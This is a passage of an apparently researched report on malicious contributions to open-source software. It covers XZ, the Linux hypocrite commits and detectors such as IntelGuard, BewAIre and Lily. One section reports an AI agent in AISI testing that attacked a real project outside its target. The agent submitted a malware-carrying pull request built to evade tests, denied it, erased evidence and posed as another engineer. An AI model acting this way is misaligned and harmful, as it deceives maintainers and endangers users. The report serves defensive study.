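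Reading every diff would not have been enough to understand the attack, but it might have led a reviewer to ask which test needed the new test files. Freund pointed out that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, so there would have been no good answer, although developers do sometimes add data before they write the test. The project also had almost nobody to review the changes. Jia Tan could add the files without approval, and the only other maintainer was an overworked volunteer who had come to depend on Jia Tan's help.

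Some of Jia Tan's other changes were in plain view. One contained a stray full stop that disabled a protective feature in XZ. Collin later removed the full stop and described it as sabotage, but before the backdoor was discovered it would have passed for a typing error. In November 2021 Jia Tan had also offered libarchive, a library that reads and writes archive files, a patch to improve an error message. The patch also replaced a safer way of printing text with a less safe one. A maintainer accepted it, and the project undid it after Freund's discovery. It could have been an early test of what reviewers would let through, or just carelessness. The whole diff is public but doesn't settle which, so this is the deniable case in Thomas and Francillon's scheme.

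### Deliberately faulty patches for Linux

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software via Hypocrite Commits* (2021), Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota set out to test whether reviewers could catch changes of this kind. They used "hypocrite commit" to mean a change that fixes a small fault but creates a more serious one. They reasoned that a program as large as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, contains many places where some of the conditions for a vulnerability already exist, and that a patch that looks helpful can supply the missing condition. They focused on flaws in which a program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, because the release and the later use may be far apart in the code and a reviewer who reads only the changed lines may see neither.

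In August 2020 the researchers emailed a few such patches to kernel maintainers under invented names, and the paper reported on three of them. Their protocol was to wait until a maintainer indicated that a patch looked good, then immediately point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch and supply a correct version. They concluded that it was practical for a malicious contributor to get vulnerabilities into open-source projects, and attributed this to the size of the code, the shortage of reviewers and the custom of assuming good faith.

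The objections were mostly about consent. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, had spent time on patches whose senders were deceiving them, and a mistake in the study's protocol could have put a real vulnerability into an enormous number of devices. The university's ethics board had judged that the study was not research on human subjects. Wu and Lu defended that judgement by saying they were studying the patching process, not individual behaviour. The distinction is weak, since the process consists largely of individuals reading email. They also suggested that projects require contributors to promise not to introduce bugs on purpose, but a malicious contributor would presumably make that promise too.

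The dispute grew in April 2021, when another researcher in Lu's group submitted some poor patches to the kernel. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, thought they were part of the experiment, wrote that "our community does not appreciate being experimented on", and refused further contributions from the university. He also proposed undoing 190 earlier commits from its email addresses. The researchers answered that the new patches came from an unrelated project, a tool for finding bugs automatically. They apologised in an open letter for not consulting the community, and explained that they hadn't asked permission because maintainers would then have been looking for the faulty patches. They withdrew the paper shortly afterwards.

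That explanation has some merit, since a warning would have changed what the study measured. But a warning didn't have to name a date or a patch. Companies test staff with fake phishing emails on similar terms, after someone with authority has agreed. The researchers could have sought agreement from a few senior kernel developers who then stayed out of the reviews.

The kernel community's investigation weakened the paper's conclusion. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, which kernel developers elect, reported in May 2021 that developers had caught or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment. A maintainer did accept one patch that the researchers had intended to be faulty, but it was correct because they had misunderstood the code. The experiment included too few patches to show much about reviewers in general. Also, maintainers who ignored a patch had not detected anything,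 and those who objected were objecting to bad code, probably without suspecting its author's motives.

A reviewer who knew the surrounding code could have found the flaw by reading the diff. Reviewers could not see the researchers' purpose, but they did not need to know it to reject the patch.

The board also organised an audit of 435 commits from people at the university. Reviewers judged 349 of them correct. Another 39 were faulty and still needed fixing, and 25 more were faulty but had already been fixed by later commits. The remaining 22 were obsolete, predated the research group or were withdrawn from the audit at the author's request. Nobody showed that any of the 64 faulty commits was deliberate, and they appear to be honest mistakes. All 64 had passed review, although reviewers had stopped a handful of planted flaws.

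The audit also shows roughly how well an email address indicated bad intent. Reverting every commit from a university address would have undone at least 349 sound changes and missed the experimental patches, which came from Gmail accounts under invented names.

### An AI agent offers a bug fix

In July 2026 the deceptive contributor was an AI system. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well several models could break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. One agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted-access model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work.

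The agent's target was a simulated network, but it searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found a repository whose name matched one of its keywords. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) describes how the repository led the agent to a developer whose email domain matched an entry on the agent's own machine. The agent concluded that a computer inside the test would automatically install the developer's software, so malicious code added to that software would reach the test network. This was false, and the developer, the project and its users had nothing to do with AISI.

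The project was myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. The agent opened a pull request that fixed a crash but also contained code that would have downloaded and run malware on myNetwork developers' computers. Through the project's release process, it could also have reached everyone who later installed the program. The agent wrote the malicious code to stay inactive during automated tests, so the maintainer could not have detected it from the test results, but the code was in the diff.

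Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas with no connection to the project, saw them. He told Reuters, in an interview that Carrier Management (2026) republished, that he was looking for open-source work to put on his résumé after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications. He posted a warning that the pull request hid malware. The agent denied it and rewrote the branch's history to remove the evidence. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to say that an independent check had found nothing wrong.

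Demir said that these replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". Before he was sure, he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Both checks supported his original reading. The maintainer agreed and closed the pull request "for security reasons". The isolation was important because the agent briefly gained access to the environment where Demir ran the code, as shown in a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026).

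AISI's public summary credits a human maintainer with catching the code and separately mentions a member of the public who tested it. In Reuters' fuller account, the maintainer acted after Demir's warning. We can't tell whether the maintainer would have found the code without it. AISI learned of the incident separately on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. By then the agent had been working on the attack for more than a day.

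AISI went back over all 122 runs of the exercise, which involved seven models, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 belonged to the single chain of events around myNetwork. Counting affected runs gives a slightly better comparison of the two models than counting actions. Both of Sol's actions occurred in one of its 35 runs, which leaves 9 of 43 for Mythos 5. Even this comparison is shaky. The Hacker News notes that AISI's report does not establish that the models faced matching conditions, and the runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind.

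AISI can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, because the events were few and the conditions unusual. It also notes that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the intended limits, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, a point OpenAI also makes in its account of the two actions by Sol. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this had depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

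It is also unclear whether the agent understood that it was deceiving real people. AISI returned to this question in October, rerunning the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a separate set of simulated projects, again with safeguards off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of samples, against 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5, though Astra may have acted partly because it suspected that nothing was real.

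The agent's beliefs made no difference to the maintainer of myNetwork, because the pull request would have infected the same computers whether it came from a criminal or from an agent that had misread a test.

### Code, conduct and luck

| Case | What the change claimed to be | What reviewers could see | What gave it away | Was the diff enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| event-stream | A small new function, using another package | A new name on a list of required packages | A warning from a new version of Node.js | No, the malicious code came later and elsewhere |
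| XZ Utils | New test data | Compressed files that nobody can read by eye | Slow logins and memory errors on a test machine | No, part of the attack was only in the release |
| Linux patches | Fixes for minor bugs | All of the faulty code | Reviewers' technical objections, where they replied | Yes, with knowledge of the surrounding code |
| myNetwork | A fix for a crash | The malicious lines, next to a working fix | A bystander who read the code and then ran it | Yes, though running it settled the matter |

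The diff was enough to reveal the malicious change only when the contributor needed someone's approval, because the attacker then had to show a reviewer something. An attacker who already controls the project can put the harmful part where nobody will look. The attackers behind SolarWinds, and behind the 2025 compromises of the developer tools tj-actions and Nx, also reached users without asking a maintainer to approve the malicious code. Better review of pull requests, by people or by AI, would therefore have done little in several of the most damaging cases. Comparing each release with its public source, and watching for changes in the packages a project relies on, would have had a better chance of catching the attacks.

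The contributors' conduct also left evidence, but it is hard to use. At XZ and myNetwork, accounts with no history showed up to support a change or pressure a maintainer. A maintainer could reasonably discount approval from an unknown account, since creating one takes almost no effort. Pressure is more ambiguous, because users with a real grievance are often rude and impatient. Offers of help, which preceded two of these attacks, are also what most tired maintainers hope for.

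A contributor's record would have misled reviewers at XZ. Jia Tan had done more than two years of good work, so a reviewer who gave weight to past behaviour would have trusted Jia Tan more than almost anyone else who sent patches to the project. A record is still useful against attackers who can't or won't spend that long building one. The myNetwork account was new, for instance, and so were the accounts that sent the experimental patches to Linux. But new accounts also belong to students like Demir, who was a stranger to the maintainer when he posted his warning.

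Each of these discoveries involved an improbable coincidence. Freund happened to be running a sensitive measurement, Node.js started warning about an old function in the same month that the malicious package appeared, and Demir happened to be looking for a project. But many people might have noticed something, and only one of them had to. If n people each have an independent probability p of noticing, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in 10,000, that chance is about 63% for 10,000 people and about 1% for 100.

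So the discovery of the XZ backdoor may have owed less to luck than Freund's story suggests, because many engineers run and measure Linux systems. Finding it so quickly was certainly lucky. The backdoored versions had reached the test editions of several Linux systems but had not yet spread widely to working servers, and a few more months might have changed that. A small project like myNetwork has far fewer people looking at it, so the argument from numbers applies much less. The assumption that observers judge independently is also optimistic, since several people saw the memory errors at XZ and all of them had access to the same reassuring explanation from the same trusted maintainer.

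### How well do human reviewers find flaws?

We can't estimate from four cases how often human reviewers succeed, but controlled studies have measured it for ordinary vulnerabilities. Edmundson and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None of them found all seven, and the average was between two and three. More experienced reviewers were not reliably better. Those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more flaws that didn't exist, so reviewers may have differed partly in how willing they were to report a flaw.

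These developers knew they were looking for security problems, but most people reviewing a pull request check whether the feature works and the code is tidy. Braz and colleagues, in *Less Is More* (2022), gave 150 participants a change that contained a vulnerability and asked some of them to pay attention to security. That instruction alone made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a checklist of security problems brought no significant further improvement, even when it fitted the change. The result suggests that many reviewers know enough to spot a flaw but don't think to look for one. That may be why Demir, who had no crash to fix and no stake in the feature, saw what the pull request contained.

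No author in either experiment was trying to deceive anyone. The results probably carry over to deliberate flaws disguised as accidents, since those look the same to a reviewer as real accidents. Openly malicious code like that in the myNetwork pull request may be easier to recognise, because a crash fix has no reason to download a program. However, the authors in these experiments did not argue with reviewers, whereas the agent's reply nearly led Demir to abandon the right answer he had already found.

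### Attacks that nobody has found

We know about these cases because someone noticed them or, with the Linux patches, because the researchers published. Attacks that nobody recognised are missing from the record, as they are from Thomas and Francillon's eleven backdoors, so we can't use known incidents to calculate what fraction of malicious changes human reviewers catch.

The selection also affects which clues seem important. Known attacks tend to have involved a mistake, such as a backdoor that slowed down logins or a package that set off a warning. More careful attackers would make fewer of these mistakes, so they would be underrepresented among known cases. A detector built and tested only on those cases could do well on them and still miss the attacks that matter most.

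*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm et al., 2020) studied 174 malicious packages from public registries and found that they had been available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported them. Event-stream's 46 days and XZ's 34 were short by comparison. The average covers only packages that were eventually reported, so the average for all malicious packages is presumably longer.

Publicity about one attack can bring other attempts to light. Two weeks after Freund's discovery, the Open Source Security Foundation and the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warned that XZ "may not be an isolated incident". Unfamiliar people had been emailing OpenJS to ask for maintainer status on a popular project, citing urgent vulnerabilities that they didn't specify. OpenJS refused them. The emails contained no code, and it remains unknown what the senders would have done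 with the access.

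## Can a model recognise malicious code by reading it?

A model can read every change a project receives, which few maintainers have time to do. But code shows what a change can do without showing its purpose, so a detector has to find evidence of purpose elsewhere or make an assumption about it. Detectors differ mainly in what other evidence they use and what they assume.

### How detectors get from code to a verdict

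The simplest detectors use rules that flag any package containing a function call or text pattern common in malware. In the mode that only reads code, Packj looks for 56 JavaScript functions that give access to sensitive resources. Calling these functions shows what a program can do but not whether its purpose is malicious, so Packj would also flag the photo editor's crash reporter and many other useful programs.

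Other detectors follow sensitive data, such as a stored password or the computer's name, through the program to see whether it reaches the network. GuardDog, an open-source tool from the software company Datadog, combines this tracing with simpler rules and a list of legitimate installation scripts. A program that reads the computer's name only to display it would pass the tracing test, but a crash reporter that sends the name to its makers might not.

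A learned classifier turns each package into a set of numbers and fits a boundary between the malicious and benign examples in its training data. A classifier called SAP uses 140 numbers, 65% of which count files of different types. A package it flags resembles earlier malware in these respects, which may have little to do with what the package is for.

A language model can also judge the code alone, inferring its purpose from what the model learned in training about how programs normally behave. SocketAI does this in three rounds. The model writes initial reports on the code, criticises them and then writes a final report.

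IntelGuard gives a language model known cases to compare with the new code. Its developers, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, collected 8,024 web pages from security companies and similar sources, and kept the 4,420 that explained why a piece of code was malicious. To check a new package, IntelGuard finds each call to a sensitive function and works backwards to collect the code that determines what the call does and when. A language model summarises that piece of code in words. The system then converts the code and the summary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for similar texts. It scores each known case i against the new piece of code q:

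sim(q, i) = 0.5 × cos(code of q, code of i) + 0.5 × cos(behaviour of q, behaviour of i)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The model receives the highest-scoring cases with the analysts' reasoning and decides whether the new code violates similar security principles. If it classifies any piece as malicious, IntelGuard flags the whole package.

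A detector can also run the program in an isolated environment and record what it does. This can reveal behaviour that is hard to work out by reading the code, but only if the test triggers that behaviour. The crash reporter, for example, would send nothing unless the photo editor crashed during the test.

### Eleven tools on the same packages

Guo and colleagues tested 11 tools covering all these approaches, some in several variants, on their collection of npm packages. Among the tools that simply classify packages as malicious or benign, precision ranged from 50.41% to 99.88%, varying almost as widely as recall. The table shows eight of the variants.

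| Detector | Where its evidence comes from | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, reading only | Rules about sensitive functions | 50.41% | 98.69% | 66.73% |
| Packj, running the package | Observed behaviour | 56.82% | 95.47% | 71.24% |
| GENIE | Strict data tracing | 99.76% | 46.14% | 63.10% |
| GuardDog | Data tracing and rules | 96.99% | 89.92% | 93.32% |
| SAP, decision tree | Learned boundary | 99.88% | 65.62% | 79.21% |
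| ProfMal | Learned from a map of the program's behaviour | 97.55% | 77.45% | 86.34% |
| SocketAI | A language model judging code alone | 98.21% | 44.41% | 61.16% |
| IntelGuard | A language model with known cases | 98.24% | 93.82% | 95.98% |

Packj caught nearly all the malware by flagging nearly everything, including more than 6,200 of the benign packages. GENIE requires much stronger evidence of theft, so it rarely flagged a benign package but missed over half the malicious ones. GuardDog did better than either, although this may be due as much to the malware as to the tool, since just two of its 22 rules, for installation scripts and suspicious web addresses, accounted for over 90% of its detections.

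Packj still raised 4,656 false alarms when it ran the packages, because legitimate packages also open files and contact servers.

Combining detectors helps only if they catch different malware without adding many false alarms. Treating a package as malicious when either IntelGuard or a version of the classifier MalPacDetector flags it raises F1 to 97.02%. Adding Packj to GuardDog in the same way catches 665 more malicious packages but also flags 6,015 more benign ones, which lowers precision from 97% to 50%.

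Even the best single result would produce many false alarms in a real registry. IntelGuard wrongly flagged 108 of the 7,288 benign packages, or about 1.5%. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates that PyPI, the main registry for Python, has about 73 benign packages for every malicious one. If IntelGuard kept the same recall and false positive rate at that ratio, about 46% of the packages it flagged would be malicious (0.938 / (0.938 + 73 × 0.0148)). This estimate may be too pessimistic because the benchmark is biased towards popular packages.

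The scores also depend on the experts who decided which packages were malicious. All three experts agreed on 97.4% of the packages they reviewed. The average agreement between pairs was 0.78 on Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance: κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance). The review took about 287 expert-hours and overturned more than a sixth of the malware labels.

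That is a little over two minutes of expert time per package, divided among three people. Most of this malware was probably obvious to a specialist who knew where to look. The experts judged intent at the places flagged by GuardDog and OSSGadget, another tested tool, without reading the whole package. This may have slightly favoured the two tools in the comparison. The number of overturned labels also suggests that studies using unchecked public malware lists are partly measuring mistakes in those lists.

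### Do known cases explain the 49-point gap?

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, but their recall differed by 49 percentage points. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how each system structures the evidence it gives the model, and emphasise that only IntelGuard retrieves known cases.

But the two systems also differ in other ways. SocketAI's second round tells the model to challenge its own judgements of malice, which led it to downgrade correct verdicts. SocketAI also ignores everything after the first 20 files, and many malicious packages scored just below the threshold for being flagged. Guo and colleagues rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the commercial service from the company Socket may do better.

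The experiments in the IntelGuard paper suggest that retrieval explains only a small part of the gap between IntelGuard and SocketAI on ordinary code. In a test on 1,028 malicious npm packages, IntelGuard missed 24, a language model without retrieved cases missed 44, and SocketAI missed about 580. Asking a model whether the code was malicious therefore caught about 96% of the malware, and most of SocketAI's misses seem to have come from its design.

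Retrieving known cases helped much more when the code was hard to read. On Python packages scrambled by an automatic tool, Guo and colleagues report accuracy of 96.50% for IntelGuard and 52.82% for a model judging the code alone. On ordinary Python packages, the figures were 99.00% and 96.99%. The comparison is not quite fair, because IntelGuard used GPT-4.1 mini, while the models without retrieval were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

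Retrieval can also supply facts that are not in the code. One package made a web request and sent no sensitive data, so a model that read only the code classified it as benign. IntelGuard flagged the package because the web address matched one in a documented campaign of packages with misleading names.

Wenbo Guo is the first author of both the IntelGuard paper and the benchmark that ranks IntelGuard first. The two projects drew on the same public database of malicious packages, so IntelGuard's library may have described some of the packages in the benchmark. This overlap probably doesn't explain IntelGuard's success, since the main tests in the IntelGuard paper excluded it and recall on npm was still 97.67%. In another test, with 959 malicious Python packages published after the model's training data ended, accuracy was 98.31%. IntelGuard also found 54 previously unreported malicious packages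 on PyPI between July and October 2025. PyPI's administrators confirmed 24 of them, and the other 30 disappeared from the registry before the researchers could report them.

### Why learned classifiers got worse

A classifier trained on old malware can become outdated. The decision-tree version of SAP caught 87.15% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39.49% of those from 2023. ProfMal, a much newer and more elaborate classifier, fell from 90.42% to 65.93% over the same years. Cerebro, which uses a small language model trained on sequences of program behaviour, dropped from 76.61% on malware from 2022 to 27.04% on malware from 2024 and 2025.

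Guo and colleagues found that malicious packages had become simpler, contrary to the usual explanation that attackers became more sophisticated. The average malicious package made 12.52 calls to sensitive functions in 2021 and 6.82 in 2023, and fewer packages contained disguised code. Malware came to look more like ordinary software, a change they call "concept convergence". SAP had learned to recognise features of elaborate malware that the newer packages no longer had.

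IntelGuard's recall stayed above 91% in every period from 2021 onwards, and GuardDog's recovered to 91.42% after a decline. Guo and colleagues attribute GuardDog's recovery to updates of its rules, but they ran one fixed version of each tool on malware from every year. The GuardDog rules and the IntelGuard library could reflect what analysts learned from attacks in those years. A fairer test of whether the tools become outdated would use a version of each from a set date and run it only on later malware, as the IntelGuard paper did with its 959 Python packages.

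The decline still matters even for a reviewing agent that uses no learned classifier. If a malicious change can consist of a few ordinary calls, a detector has to consider what those calls do in this program and can't rely on the change looking strange.

### Right verdicts, wrong reasons

Language models vary greatly in how well they recognise malicious code. Ryan and colleagues tested 13 of them, each with up to five kinds of prompt and three settings for the randomness of the output. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most models caught the malware but raised many false alarms. Recall fell below one half in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and setting, but precision did so in 51%.

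Scores depended heavily on the prompt. A plain request for a verdict gave an average F1 of 0.74, but adding a few worked examples reduced it to 0.23. Flagging every file in the test would have scored about 0.18, so most models did little better than that when given examples, although GPT-4.1 scored a perfect 1.

Examples hurt here, whereas IntelGuard's known cases helped, possibly because IntelGuard chooses cases that resemble the code under review and includes an expert's explanation of each. Generic examples may have biased weaker models towards labelling any code as malicious.

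The study collected 4,070 packages, but these scores come from a test on one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 benign packages, so each missed malicious file lowers recall by ten percentage points. One model scored 0 at one randomness setting and 1 at another, with the same kind of prompt. The benign packages had at most 260 lines, so the test is weak evidence of how well models find a few harmful lines in a large change. All the models are far behind the strongest ones available at the end of 2026, so the lower scores probably understate what a current reviewing agent can do.

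A larger experiment tested whether the models could explain what made a package malicious. It used 370 malicious packages, with labels for 47 specific signs in seven broad categories. The average F1, weighted by how common each label was, was 0.69 for the categories and 0.48 for the specific signs. The models missed 29.3% of cases where a package ran system commands, which are visible in the text, and 87.9% of cases of "decoy functionality", where a package performs a real function as cover for its malicious part.

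A model that missed the decoy label might still have flagged something else in the package's code. But the result suggests that models are better at recognising a familiar dangerous operation than at working out what role an innocent-looking feature plays. Ryan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and recommend using models to select packages for human review but not to explain what those packages do.

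Longer code made the explanations worse. Average F1 for specific signs fell from 0.49 in medium-sized packages to 0.38 in large ones (more than 34 lines). Many ordinary pull requests are longer than that.

### Reading pull requests at Datadog

A reviewing agent usually sees a diff rather than a whole package. Datadog built a system called BewAIre to read its own developers' pull requests, nearly 10,000 a week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the system in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It extracts the diff and adds information such as the author and the type of project. A language model classifies the change as benign or malicious and explains any malicious verdict. Datadog's security engineers investigate the alerts.

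Some diffs are too long for the model to read reliably, so BewAIre splits them into pieces. If the model classifies any piece as malicious, BewAIre classifies the whole change as malicious. This stops harmless code from diluting the evidence, but long legitimate changes have more chances to trigger a false alarm.

Datadog ran BewAIre on the malicious commits from the tj-actions and Nx attacks, and it classified both as malicious. In the tj-actions commit, it found code that collected secrets from the memory of the machines that build software and printed them in a log. It also noted a misleading commit message and a missing signature. In the Nx commit, it found code that took the token used to publish the project's packages and sent it to an unrelated web address. Both explanations cite the type of data involved, and the second also cites the recipient, which is close to what a reviewer should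 ask about telemetry.

Both attacks were already public when Datadog reported these verdicts. They were also fairly obvious to anyone reading the code, because neither commit presented the theft as a feature users might want. But the attackers had got around review, so a system that automatically read every commit could have been useful even if it recognised only obvious theft.

BewAIre's early prototypes had a false positive rate of over 10%. Datadog reports that the rate fell below 0.03% over the next six months, or about three false alarms a week at Datadog's volume. The team improved the prompt, added known mistakes to the model's instructions, excluded patterns it considered safe and collected more examples. The team also ran the system for several months while security staff checked every alert, and had its own testers try to fool the system.

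A test set of hundreds of changes is too small to establish a false-alarm rate of 0.03%. One false alarm in 900 legitimate changes would be a rate of 0.11%. If a detector raises no false alarms in n legitimate changes, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is the p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly 3/n. Datadog would therefore need about 10,000 legitimate changes without a false alarm to show that the rate was below 0.03%. It handles that many in a week, so its months of live use could support the figure.

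Live use is much less informative about recall, because nobody knows how many malicious changes passed without an alert. On the test set, Lamb and colleagues report balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of recall and the share of legitimate changes that the detector passes. If this figure comes from the same test as the 0.03% rate, recall was at least about 87%, so BewAIre may have missed up to one in eight malicious changes. They also say that, in another collection, BewAIre caught every malicious commit connected with known npm compromises.

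In 2026 Datadog added a second stage, described in *From single pull requests to full software packages* by Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues. A cheap model reads every change and passes suspicious ones to a stronger agent, which can look up the author's history, earlier commits and the other packages the change relies on. On 690 test diffs, this raised accuracy from 97.4% to 99.86% and cut false positives from 17 to none. One error remained, presumably a malicious change that the system missed.

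The 17 false positives amount to a rate of at least 2.5%, more than eighty times the figure in the first article. The first stage may have been designed to flag more changes, or the test changes may have been harder to classify. A false positive rate depends on both the detector and the changes it is tested on. Zero false positives in 690 diffs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

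The second stage seems to be an improvement because it lets a model check facts that are missing from the diff. In one real attack, the first stage detected that a pull request would download and run outside code, and the second-stage agent found that the contributor's account was seven days old and had no followers. The code was already damning, but such checks could also help with an ambiguous change, for instance by finding out who owns the server that receives a crash report.

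Datadog has since extended BewAIre to whole packages. Doutre and colleagues report that it detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages and flagged a compromised release of the node-ipc package within five minutes. They also call the system "not foolproof". Datadog offers malicious pull request detection to its customers, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

### Looking for behaviour that is new and unusual

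A reviewer can avoid some of the difficulty of reading code by comparing how the program behaves before and after a change. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool that makes this comparison to look for backdoors. Lily uses fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each input, it records which types of system call the program makes. System calls are requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.

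Let P_new(x) be the set of system-call types that the new version makes on input x, and P_old(x) the set that the old version makes. Lily also keeps a collection R of inputs from tests of earlier versions. It flags input x only if

P_new(x) ≠ P_new(r) for every r in R, and P_new(x) ≠ P_old(x).

Lily flags behaviour only if it is unusual for the new version and absent from the old version on the same input. A legitimate update often adds new behaviour, but that behaviour usually appears on ordinary inputs too, so Lily treats it as normal. A backdoor that opens only for a secret username is more likely to meet both conditions.

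Lily ran for ten minutes on each change, and the researchers repeated every experiment 20 times. It detected backdoors in 90% of runs on single commits and 83% of runs on whole releases. It raised false alarms in 0.2% of runs on legitimate commits and 4.3% of runs on legitimate releases. These rates were low because Lily flagged only behaviour that was both unusual and new. When it flagged all unusual behaviour, the false alarm rates were 14% for commits and 20% for releases, and when it flagged all new behaviour they were 10% and 58%.

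Lily also shows a maintainer which changed lines led to the behaviour. In a compromised release of vsFTPd, a program for transferring files, it narrowed 1,407 lines of differences to seven. A person could then see that those lines gave an outsider control of the server. It seems sensible to have Lily find the relevant lines and a person judge their purpose.

The test included only 13 backdoors, three real and ten made by researchers, from a collection that Kokkonis and colleagues helped to create. Lily also can't judge code that its inputs never reach. In 337 ordinary commits, fuzzing reached an average of only about 32% of the changed lines, mostly because the projects' own testing set-ups were incomplete. Lily's detection rate on other backdoors could therefore be lower.

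### Separating abuse from accident

None of these detectors gives a general rule for deciding whether harmful behaviour is deliberate, but a study of agent skills does. Skills are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend what a coding agent can do, and many run with all the permissions of the user who installs them. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries and looked for malicious ones.

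Under their rule, a malicious skill must show at least one of these behaviours: stealing credentials, sending out sensitive data, running code from outside, abusing permissions, manipulating the agent or containing hidden functions. The way it is built must also indicate intentional abuse rather than a bug.

To apply the rule, they searched the code and instructions for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in isolation with fake passwords and keys, and watched whether it tried to send them anywhere. Warning signs appeared in 762 skills. Two researchers then independently compared what each skill's documentation promised with what the skill did. They confirmed a skill as malicious only if both considered this at least probable, which left 157. The two agreed on 94.5% of cases (κ = 0.89).

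Most of the 605 skills that produced warning signs but were not confirmed as malicious in the final test were legitimate tools with security functions, such as password managers. Judging by code patterns alone would have wrongly labelled many of them malicious.

In 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73.2%), the researchers found functions that a user could not have inferred from the documentation. One work-automation skill took credentials and sent them to a service labelled "analytics". That label would have made sense for a telemetry feature, but the researchers used fake credentials to check what a skill actually sent. The data sent is stronger evidence of malice than the presence of a network call, although even an undocumented transfer could sometimes come from carelessness.

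Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their method, measured on 150 confirmed malicious skills and 150 benign ones. They chose the benign skills only from those in which the initial search had found nothing suspicious, so the test left out legitimate tools that look dangerous, which are the hardest cases. The registries removed all 157 skills that the researchers reported. This is some evidence for the verdicts, but a registry loses little by removing a skill that somebody has called malicious.

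The method may also have missed a great deal. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates and concluded that 93.2% contained code that runs only under conditions the test had not created. If the sample is representative, about 3,850 candidates contain such code. They treat these as potential threats and the 157 as a lower bound, but it's hard to know how many are harmful without seeing the code run.

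### Does success on known malware carry over to a disguised feature?

Most known malware is not well disguised. Guo and colleagues found that 80.3% of their malicious packages used none of the eight kinds of evasion they looked for. They suggest that attackers had little reason to evade detection because npm did not scan packages before publication. High scores on this malware may therefore be weak evidence that a model would catch a careful attacker who expects a reviewer.

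Some of the strongest clues also stop being useful when the malicious change is a telemetry feature. On average, the tools caught 40.0% of malicious packages that collected data, 72.2% of those that sent data out, and 85.4% of those that did both. But a legitimate crash reporter also does both, and a detector that learns to accept it may accept a malicious version too.

Human analysts rely heavily on a similar clue. The IntelGuard paper sorted 7,889 explanations from security reports and found that 58% relied on a conflict between what a package did and what it was for, such as a charting library that gave an outsider control of the computer. The request for a crash reporter explains why the program collects data and contacts a server. Any remaining conflict is in details such as an extra field in the report or an unfamiliar recipient, and a misleading description might explain those away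 too.

Lily would not settle the question either, because the honest and suspicious crash reporters compared earlier could make the same types of system call. Lily doesn't record which data the program sends or who receives it.

There are still reasons to expect some success. BewAIre's explanation of the Nx attack mentioned the recipient and the stolen token, so models can identify the details that matter. An agent that can investigate who owns a server or the history of a project has more evidence than a model given only the code. Models have also improved a lot since GPT-4.1, which already made almost no mistakes in the small Python test.

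A direct test would use pairs of features that do the same job, one legitimate and one malicious, like those two crash reporters. Datadog's test set comes closest because it includes legitimate changes that look risky and simulated attacks that are hard to detect, but Datadog doesn't report separate results for them. The other studies mostly compare known malware with popular or very small packages, so a model can often classify them correctly without identifying what a feature is for.

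For now, a detector's clean verdict is only weak evidence that a telemetry feature or updater is legitimate. A reviewing agent may be more useful if it lists what the feature collects, where the data goes and what the program does with the server's reply. The maintainer should check that list against the code, because the models in Ryan and colleagues' study were much worse at explaining malicious packages than at detecting them.

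## Does the stated reason for a change help a reviewer or mislead it?

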